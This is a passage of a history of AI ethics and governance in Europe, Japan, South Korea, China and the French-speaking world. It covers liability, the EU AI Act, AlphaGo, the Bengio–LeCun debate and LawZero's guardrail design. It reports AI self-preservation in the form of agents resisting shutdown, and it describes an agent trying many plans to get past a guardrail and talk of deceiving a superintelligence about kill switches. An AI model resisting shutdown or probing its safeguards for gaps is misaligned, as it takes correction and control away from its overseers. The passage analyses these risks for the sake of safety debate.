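| Electronic person with insurance | €0 | €0 | €400,000 | €0 |
| Insurance held by the delivery firm | €0 | – | €400,000 | €0 |

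The cyclist's outcome is the same in the last two rows because insurance covers the harm in both. A legislature can require the robot's owner to carry insurance, as it does with car owners, without making the robot a legal person. Personhood would not solve the problem of a program that runs on rented computers and has no traceable owner, because somebody would still have to register it as an electronic person and pay its premiums.

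The rules also affect how many accidents happen. Suppose 10,000 such robots cause five accidents like this one a year, at a total cost of €2 million. A better sensor would cost €100 per robot per year, or €1 million in total. It would be worth fitting if it prevented four of the five accidents, because that would save €1.6 million.

- If the maker always pays, it saves €1.6 million by spending €1 million, so it fits the sensor.
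- If injured people can prove a defect in only 60% of cases, the maker saves 0.6 × €1.6 million = €960,000, and leaves the sensor out.
- If the maker only has to refill the robots' funds, it saves 4 × €20,000 = €80,000, and leaves the sensor out.
- If owners buy insurance, the premium before the insurer's costs falls from €200 to €40 per robot. Owners save €160 and will pay the extra €100 for the safer model.

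Insurance gives the right result here only if insurers charge less for safer models. If every robot had the same premium, nobody would gain by paying for the sensor.

### What Europe did instead

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the companies that make and use AI and does not make AI systems legal persons. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not fill the gap that RoboLaw left.

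The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Under the act as passed, the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better methods let companies build equally capable models with less of it, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

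The code of practice that explains these duties requires providers who sign it to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Parliament had cut the first of these from Delvaux's draft. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. This part of European law therefore owes more to the international debate on AI risk, conducted mostly in English, than to the roboethics discussed at Sanremo.

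Most of the act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk.

In February 2025 the Commission also announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for a separate directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped injured people obtain evidence and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm.

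A revised product liability directive remains, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Courts may presume a defect when a maker withholds evidence, or when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These presumptions would help the cyclist. They could also change the maker's decision about the sensor, because installing it saves the maker money once injured people win more than 62.5% of their cases.

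## Japan, South Korea and the effect of AlphaGo, 2004 to 2026

In February 2004, a month after the Sanremo symposium, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, issued a World Robot Declaration. They expected next-generation robots to live alongside people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also promised to create a market for these robots through test zones, technical standards and public purchasing. The declaration is closer to a market forecast than to a code of ethics, since it contains nothing about what to do if a robot fails in its role as a partner.

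### The journal cover and Article 9

Japan's AI researchers set up an ethics committee ten years later, after an embarrassment over a journal cover. Their professional body, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, wanted ordinary people to read its journal and held a competition for a new cover. Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) report in *Announcement on name change and new cover design* that about 100 designs arrived in four weeks, and that the winner came first with both the editors and the general public. It depicted an intelligent vacuum cleaner as a young woman holding a broom, with a cable plugged into her back. Matsuo and Kurihara worried in print that the design might not suit an academic journal, but they did not mention how it portrayed women.

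Other people objected to the cover, and the society soon apologised, as *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) reports. Ema (2018) says in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema* that the dispute made the society think about its social responsibilities. The society's ethics committee dates from 2014, and Matsuo was its chair by 2017.

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2017) adopted the committee's guidelines, which have nine articles. The first eight apply to the organization's members. Article 5 makes them responsible for keeping AI under control, and Article 7 requires them to warn all of society if they find a potential danger. Article 9 applies to AI itself, which must follow the same policies as the members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

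Taken literally, this would require an AI system to help keep AI under control, itself included, under Article 5, and to report its own dangerous faults under Article 7. Developers would welcome such a system, but nobody in 2017 knew how to build one, and Article 9 leaves open who is responsible if a system falls short. Members of the European Parliament had concluded that same month that Asimov's laws could only bind designers, producers and operators.

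In a statement of 28 February 2017, the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence mentioned the European discussion of legal personhood and compared Article 9 with Asimov's laws, so the idea was not an independent invention. The committee claimed that the idea would appeal particularly to Japanese people, because anyone who grew up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon could easily imagine AI as a member of society. It wanted Article 9 to start a discussion and had no immediate plan to check research against the guidelines. Ema is more critical. She attributes the article to the researchers' desire to create something like a human being, and points out that many human beings still lack rights.

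### Controllability at Takamatsu

Meanwhile, the Japanese government had begun to consider human control of AI. At a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in 2025, proposed international principles for developing AI. Her officials at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications handed out a sheet listing eight principles, titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The third was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".

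Fear of losing control of AI was part of the motive. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) connected the plan with calls to stop AI programs from running out of control and harming people, and with predictions that AI would overtake the human brain by 2045. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had given the same year for the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, so the date probably came from English-language sources.

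The Japan Times (2016) also mentioned AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind. AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016. But the match cannot have started the ministry's work. Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, dates the ministry's first expert group to early 2015 and the first meeting of a larger one to February 2016.

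Tsuchiya's *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), a presentation for the ministry, reports that the other countries agreed to Takaichi's proposal, but according to The Japan Times, Takaichi told reporters that they generally supported further discussion. The closing press conference is transcribed in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In their statements there, the British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates spoke about internet access, data and connected devices, and none mentioned AI, which suggests that it was not their main concern.

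In 2016 the ministry wanted developers to ensure human control, but in the full draft of July 2017 its experts weakened the principle of controllability, asking developers only to "pay attention to" it. The attached comments are more specific and suggest human supervision and ways to shut a system down or disconnect it from the network. Kozuka notes that the drafters avoided the question of liability and did not mention enforcement. He suspects they wanted to give developers a safe harbour, so that a company that had followed the guidelines could at least show good faith after an accident.

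Still, the Japanese initiative had consequences abroad. G7 ministers meeting in Turin in 2017 acknowledged the debate begun at Takamatsu. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 followed in June. Japan worked through the G7 again in 2023, when it chaired the group and led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies.

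### Do the Japanese love robots?

Kozuka looked for signs of the supposed Japanese love of robots in the 2017 draft and found none. The Japanese do not like robots more than other people do. People who believe they do usually explain it by saying that Buddhists and followers of Shinto allow that objects may have spirits (the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature), while Christians separate things with souls from things without. They also point to the many good robots in Japanese comics.

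*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. The Japanese participants were significantly more worried about robots' effect on society. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5, where a higher score is more negative. It omits Mexico, which had only 21 participants.

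| Country | People | Interacting with robots | Robots' effect on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

The Japanese participants were fairly relaxed about talking to robots but had the most negative score on emotions, although on that measure only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant. About half of all participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these people were more favourable to robots. They made up 60% of the Japanese group and 38% of the German one, so the averages may overstate how favourable the Japanese were relative to the Germans.

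People may also give the answer they think others expect, so MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, used an implicit test on staff at an American and a Japanese university. In this kind of test, people sort pictures and words with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "robot" shares a key with "bad" than with "good" probably has a less pleasant association with robots. Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both associated robots with weapons.

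*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used both a questionnaire and an implicit test in Japan and the Netherlands. In the younger sample, the Japanese were less negative on the questionnaire, scoring 38.0 against 43.6 for the Dutch, but the difference was only borderline significant. In the older sample, the total scores were practically equal. The implicit test showed no difference between the countries in either sample. Only 320 of the 669 people who signed up finished the study, and most of those who dropped out partway were Japanese.

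Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese a picture of a street-cleaning robot about a metre tall. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans averaged 5.74 for acceptance and 2.21 for fear, while the Japanese averaged 5.44 and 2.77. The Japanese answers were less spread out on 19 of the 21 measures. Japanese participants may have avoided the ends of the scale, which would make their acceptance look lower and their fear higher even if they felt the same as the Germans. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Japanese also expected to enjoy the robot more.

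Any special Japanese fondness for robots is probably too small or too changeable for these studies to find consistently. Some polls do, however, find low anxiety about AI in Japan. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 12% of young adults in Japan called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 13% in Italy, 21% in South Korea and 40% in the United States. Italy's similar figure suggests that concern can be this low without the influence of Shinto.

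### Yamakawa's plans for living with superintelligence

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a former editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal, co-founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in 2015. Its members want to build human-level AI by copying the way the brain combines specialised parts. He told the Future of Life Institute (2017), an American organisation concerned with existential risk, that the initiative hoped for a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity.

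His later work is much more pessimistic. Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive, that people will be unable to control it, and that it will put its own survival first. He takes these premises largely from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the American researcher Stephen Omohundro, but the research programme he builds on them is more his own. Researchers would study what a superintelligence might want, look for ways to make it benevolent, help people adapt to living under its influence, and estimate when it would stop needing humans.

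Some of the proposals are odd. Yamakawa suggests that people might deceive a superintelligence into thinking they have various kill switches. He admits that this could destroy its trust in them, and he published the idea on a public website, where the superintelligence could read it. But the general approach is sensible, because preparing for a disaster does not imply wanting one.

In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose handing the leading role to a society of digital life forms so that life can continue forever. Matsuo's committee, by contrast, made researchers responsible for keeping AI under control. The proposal is reasonable only if the digital life forms would treat people well. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) hypothesizes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions.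 If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, its benevolence would depend entirely on those conditions, and somebody would have to bring them about before the handover, when people still have some control.

*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* contrasts this approach with Western "guardrails" and "alignment", and appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions. The attitude studies provide little evidence of that tradition. Even if Japanese people did welcome robots, that would not be evidence of how robots would behave toward them.

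### AlphaGo in Seoul

Go was hard for computers because players choose among up to 361 points, and the board has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Kolmogorov had thought a machine could go through about 10¹⁰ cases one by one, far fewer than Go would require. DeepMind's engineers used two neural networks to focus AlphaGo's search on a few promising lines of play. They trained the first on about 30 million positions from human games to predict what a strong player would do, then improved it by making it play against itself. The second network estimated who was winning.

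AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one. DeepMind put the worldwide audience at more than 200 million. The Taiwanese-born investor Kai-Fu Lee later wrote that more than 280 million had watched in China alone, so at least one of these figures is unreliable.

Two moves became famous. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, a stone placed unusually far from the edge, looked like a mistake to several commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in ten thousand, and it won the game. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as unlikely. AlphaGo answered badly but still rated its position as good until about move 87, by which time it was losing.

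Lem worried that if a black box regulated society, people could not tell its mistakes from its deeper plans. Experts took AlphaGo's good plan at move 37 for a mistake, and at move 79 AlphaGo made a real mistake without detecting it. A game of Go ends within hours and has a winner, so everyone learns which moves were mistakes. A ministry that followed a program's economic advice might still not know after decades whether the advice was a mistake.

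The South Korean government drew a different lesson. On 17 March, two days after the last game, it announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials can hardly have designed the programme in two days, so the match probably affected the timing of the announcement and how much publicity they gave it. Park was afraid of falling behind, much as Schlesinger had been when he warned Kennedy about Soviet cybernetics.

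Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The AlphaGo match may have contributed to this difference, but people who like technology also read more about it.

### A "Sputnik moment" for China?

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and pointed out that the Chinese government published its national AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat. The government was already drafting the plan before the match, so the timing is weaker evidence that the defeat prompted it.

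| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | The government issues Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that favours robots and automated factories |
| July 2015 | Its "Internet Plus" guidelines include AI among eleven priority areas |
| 15 March 2016 | AlphaGo completes its victory over Lee Sedol |
| 16 March 2016 | The legislature approves a five-year plan that calls for breakthroughs in AI |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year plan for AI under Internet Plus |
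| March 2017 | The premier mentions AI in the annual report to the legislature |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The government publishes its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |

China had an AI policy before AlphaGo. The five-year plan came a day after the Seoul match, but it was nearly finished before the first game. The ministries' plan of May 2016 carried out the guidelines of 2015. Ke's defeat is especially unlikely to have caused the 2017 plan, because governments seldom draft a national strategy in eight weeks. The authorities also stopped Chinese media from broadcasting his games live, which suggests they did not treat the match as a national awakening.

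Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible influence on China's 2017 AI plan, because it came sixteen months earlier and the plan was far more ambitious than its predecessors. But Chinese planners also read two reports on AI that the White House published in October 2016, so we can't separate the two influences by their dates. Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, also had an interest in a story about China suddenly recognizing the importance of AI.

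The comparison with Sputnik fits better if AlphaGo only sped up work already under way. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the shock added money and urgency. AlphaGo probably had a similar effect in China, and a more visible one in South Korea.

### South Korean robots, weapons and a chatbot

South Korea had taken up robot ethics well before AlphaGo. In 2007 its industry ministry asked a team of five, including a science-fiction writer, to draft a robot ethics charter that would protect people and robots from each other. The government hoped to put a robot in every home, and officials worried that owners might become addicted to their robots. The draft, which clearly drew on Asimov, never became binding.

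A dispute over weapons brought quicker results. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh in Australia, said they would boycott KAIST until its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He made the promise almost at once, and they called off the boycott within a week. The threat worked on KAIST because a university depends on foreign colleagues, but it gave the researchers no such leverage over Hanwha, which promised nothing. They also could not inspect the centre, so they had to rely on the president's promise.

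In December 2020 the company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student, and about 750,000 people talked to it in three weeks. It made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people and sometimes repeated what seemed to be real people's names and addresses. The company had built it from private messages that some 600,000 people had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed their love lives. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, and in April the privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, or about 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages it had used.

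### Laws, institutes and safety groups

South Korea and Britain hosted the second international AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the Korean internet company Naver and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, so one that tolerates high risk can keep the promise easily. Naver published its safety framework that June, naming loss of control and misuse as the two main risks it would assess.

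Ten governments and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work towards a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Japan had opened its institute in February 2024 and South Korea opened one that November, but neither can forbid a company from releasing a model.

The two countries' laws differ mainly in how much they require. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and give advice. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of systems used in areas such as medicine and hiring. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less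 than a third of what Scatter Lab paid, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Independent safety groups are small. The best known in Japan is the AI Alignment Network, whose director, Koichi Takahashi, described its aims in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024). On 1 January 2026 the AI Alignment Network (2026) announced a chapter for research on "intelligence symbiosis", chaired by Yamakawa, and asked for researchers, helpers and money.

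## French-language debate in Québec and France, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, the Université de Montréal, in the French-speaking Canadian province of Québec, presented draft principles for AI at a public forum. It spent most of the following year asking people for criticism of the draft, whereas Japan's AI researchers wrote their 2017 guidelines in a committee.

### The Montréal Declaration

Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) report in *Démarche et méthodologie* that the organisers held about 15 workshops, with more than 500 participants, between February and October 2018. Some were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries. Others lasted a day and included experts and professional bodies. Each table received a short story set in 2025. In one, self-driving cars have fenced lanes in Montréal, and protesters obstruct them, knowing that the cars will protect anyone in the way. Eight people at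 a library table worried about hackers, smoother routes for rich districts and losing the freedom to wander. They then wrote a newspaper front page for March 2020, announcing that libraries would teach people about autonomous vehicles.

The draft declaration had seven principles and the final version has ten: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. The university unveiled it on 4 December 2018, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The workshops influenced the final version, since participants asked for separate principles on equity and diversity and for new ones on prudence and the environment. But most participants were young and had studied beyond secondary school, and experts wrote the final text.

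The Montréal Declaration (2018) does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, but a few of its clauses are relevant to them. It says that people must always be able to verify that a system does what its makers programmed it to do, and that only human beings may decide to kill. It also says that developers should restrict access to an algorithm if its misuse would endanger public safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Jonas would have objected to the second condition because it excludes a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

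The principle of responsibility also has a gap. Under it, only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, but it is "not reasonable" to blame developers or users if a system proven reliable causes harm while they use it as intended. If a reliable delivery robot injured a cyclist, the cyclist might then have nobody to blame.

The drafters knew about the larger risks. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the first draft, had attended the January 2017 Asilomar conference in California, whose principles call for planning against existential risks. The workshops' method probably explains part of the omission, because stories set only seven years ahead left little room for superintelligence. Dilhac and Abrassart also thought that people could recognize a chatbot within minutes and that intelligent machines remained tools for well-defined tasks. In 2025,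 the year in which the stories were set, chatbots could keep up a conversation for hours, and Montréal had no fenced lanes for self-driving cars.

Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018), in *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA*, compared the Montréal draft with seven other documents, from which they extracted 230 ethical recommendations. They found that none of the seven mentioned animal welfare, while the draft covered all sentient beings. They also described the seven as far from Bostrom's existential concerns. This is odd, because the Asilomar principles, which were among the seven, address existential risk.

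### The Villani report

In September 2017, the French prime minister asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, for a national AI strategy. In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, which his team finished in six months, Villani placed the "myth of Singularity" among the stories that prominent figures in Silicon Valley promote. His main concern was dependence on American technology companies, and he wrote that France and Europe could already be regarded as "cybercolonies" in many respects. He recommended that the state concentrate on health, ecology, transport and defence, and make companies share more data. President Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI.

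The report's chapter "How Do We Stay in Control?" deals with predictive policing and autonomous weapons, but one passage describes a small case of passive loss of control. A judge who follows a program's advice to keep a prisoner in jail has little to explain, while a judge who overrules it must defend the decision. Over time, the program could end up deciding, even though the law still gives the decision to the judge.

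Both documents call for algorithms that people can inspect. Villani suggested, for example, sending a recruitment site many invented CVs from men and women with the same careers and comparing the offers. The documents differ most on weapons. The Montréal text reserves every decision to kill for humans, while Villani wanted France to lead on regulation without renouncing advanced military capabilities beforehand. He also thought of control in largely national terms.

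### Bengio against LeCun

Bengio and Yann LeCun, both born in France, worked together at Bell Labs in the 1990s and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta, and left at the end of 2025 to start a company. In 2023 Bengio began to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, which LeCun considers very unlikely. They have argued mostly in English. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, about two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side beforehand and slightly fewer afterwards.

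Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out his argument in full. Its main premises are:

1. Companies are trying to build agents, systems that plan and act on their own, with abilities beyond ours.
2. Nobody can state goals for such systems without loopholes, any more than legislators can write laws without them. Even a well-stated goal may fail, because the system can learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training.
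3. Under almost any goal, it helps to stay switched on and to gain power.

An agent could therefore successfully resist correction. The argument applies the precautionary principle because the harm would be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. Its premises come largely from Omohundro, Bostrom and other English-language authors.

LeCun answers that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argues that humans and chimpanzees have that desire because they evolved in groups with hierarchies. Orangutans are nearly as clever as chimpanzees but mostly live alone and show little interest in dominating one another. He concludes that engineers can leave the desire out of a machine.

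This is a good argument against expecting AI to behave like the jealous robots in films, but it does not address Bengio's third premise, which involves no such desire. An agent whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet still has a reason to prevent people from switching it off first. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems resisted being shut down before they had finished their tasks. These laboratory results do not show that a system could take over a country, but they are evidence against the view that only evolution produces self-preservation.

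LeCun's better reply is to propose machines that predict the results of their actions and carry out only plans that satisfy built-in guardrails, such as not hurting people. The guardrails could also forbid resisting shutdown. Somebody still has to write guardrails without loopholes, which is Bengio's second premise. LeCun expects engineers to improve them by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. The two men's underlying disagreement is over whether the early failures will be small enough for this to work.

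LeCun also argues that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, so there is plenty of time. This claim has become harder to defend as the models have improved, and even if he is right, the problem would only arrive later.

### Ganascia and the myth of the singularity

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris computer scientist who chaired the ethics committee of France's national research centre, attacked the idea of a singularity in *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017). He argued that people who predict it extrapolate from past growth in computing power, but that no physical process grows exponentially forever and faster chips do not by themselves produce intelligence. He also held that machines learn within limits set by people and do not choose their own purposes. He compared technology companies that warn about AI while building it to firefighters who start fires.

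The first objection counts against Kurzweil's date of 2045. It is much weaker against Good's argument, which requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Wiener's bottle factory example is enough to answer the second objection. The remark about firefighters may fairly describe some executives, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and Bengio was a university professor.

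### Robustly beneficial algorithms

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a Moroccan computer scientist, and Lê Nguyên Hoang, a French mathematician with a popular YouTube channel, thought the alignment problem had already arrived. In *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), they argued that the most influential AI systems were video recommenders. YouTube attributed about 70% of viewing time to its recommendations, and a program that maximises viewing time may spread anger or medical nonsense without anyone intending it.

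They aimed to make AI "robustly beneficial", meaning it should do good even when some of its data are wrong or malicious. Hoang divided the work into five parts: collect reliable data, infer the state of the world, work out what people would want on reflection, turn that into a reward, and train a system to maximise the reward. The third is by far the hardest, because what people click on is a poor guide to what they would want after thinking about it.

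The median, or middle score, is more robust to trolls than the average. If four people score a video 48, 50, 52 and 54, the average and the median are both 51. A troll who enters −1,000 drags the average down to about −159, but the median only falls to 50. The median fails if trolls make up more than half the voters, so a system also needs to detect fake accounts.

Hoang and others applied these ideas in Tournesol, a non-profit platform where volunteers compare two YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more. The software limits how far any single account can move a score. Tournesol is a serious attempt to ask people what they want algorithms to do, but its volunteers are self-selected and YouTube does not have to use their answers.

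### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, an AI that understands the world but has no goals of its own. The 2026 paper describes three stages.

As data comes in, software labels most texts as things that somebody said. If a newspaper quotes the mayor saying a bridge is safe, the system stores "the mayor said on 3 May that the bridge was safe" and treats "the bridge is safe" as a hypothesis. A program that imitates people might repeat the mayor's claim. Scientist AI could assign a 98% probability that the mayor would call the bridge safe, but only a 70% probability that it is safe.

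The predictor receives a question and its context and gives a probability. It can answer at once or work through possible explanations. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that a bridge has a hidden crack, an 80% chance that the bridge will close if it has one, and a 10% chance that it will close if it doesn't. The chance of closure is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. An immediate answer of 50% would be inconsistent with this, and training penalises such inconsistencies. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it, so the predictor should have no reason to try to influence them.

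*Guarding.* Before an answer goes out or an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system proceeds (*p*) and if it does nothing (*q*). The guardrail blocks the step if

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] > α,

where α is a limit that people set. With α = ln 2, it blocks anything that more than doubles the odds of harm. An action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, so the guardrail stops it. But raising the risk from 40% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.83, so the guardrail would let that through. A designer would probably want a limit on the absolute risk as well.

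In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers that fit together, and nothing in the training would favour that combination of errors. If a disaster required 20 such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

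The weak point is the assumption that the predictor's errors are independent. If the data contain no trace of a danger, the predictor may miss it in all 20 answers. The proof does not cover honest mistakes of this kind or deliberate misuse. The paper specifies what the labelling software must achieve but not how to write it.

Other objections concern how people would use the predictor. Anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. The American writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that such tools would lose out to agents because customers want the work done for them.

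A guardrail also has to withstand an agent that searches for its mistakes. If the guardrail approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cautions more generally that an agent rewarded for true answers in training may still be dishonest in unfamiliar situations. Bengio can answer that his predictor is not an agent, so the result applies to it only if training accidentally produces an agent.

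The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading language models give the same probability when they estimate it directly as when they reach it through explanations, and cites earlier work in which models broke even simpler rules of probability. LawZero has not yet shown that its method does better at scale. In July it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

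### Safety groups, the Paris summit and red lines

In France, students at the Écoles normales supérieures, a group of elite colleges, founded EffiSciences in 2022 to steer young scientists towards urgent problems. Its AI courses taught mainly English-language alignment research. Some of the organisers founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris in 2024, which trains researchers and advises officials. Pause IA, the French branch of a movement that began in the Netherlands, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. In Canada, a citizens' group called the Coalition pour l'IA Responsable launched nationwide on 28 January 2025, according to TVRM (2025).

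Three days later, the French government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and studying its security. The word *sécurité* in both institutes' names can mean safety or security. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry oversee INESIA, which is a partnership of four existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. It can test models but cannot forbid their release.

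France then hosted the third international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain had called the first, in 2023, a "safety" summit, but France called its own an "action" summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to CNW's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which reproduces the final statement. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India.

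The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A stricter text might have satisfied Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States. Bengio, whose International AI Safety Report had appeared less than two weeks earlier, was among those disappointed by how little the summit did about severe risks.

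CeSIA helped organise a more demanding appeal that September with the policy group The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, Hinton and ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The appeal let governments choose the lines, but its organisers suggested examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that impersonate people. The Montréal Declaration had already required chatbots to be easy to identify.

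Some of these lines would be much easier to police than others. Before a company releases a model, inspectors can test whether it can copy itself, but they have no comparable way to check what a nuclear power has connected to its missiles. They would also need access from the governments with the most to hide.

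## African relational ethics and the decolonial critique of AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, when Villani described France and Europe as "cybercolonies" in many respects, African researchers were starting to make a similar complaint about former colonies. Some base their criticism of AI on ubuntu, a southern African idea of what it is to be a person, and others on the history of colonialism.

### Ubuntu as a claim about personhood

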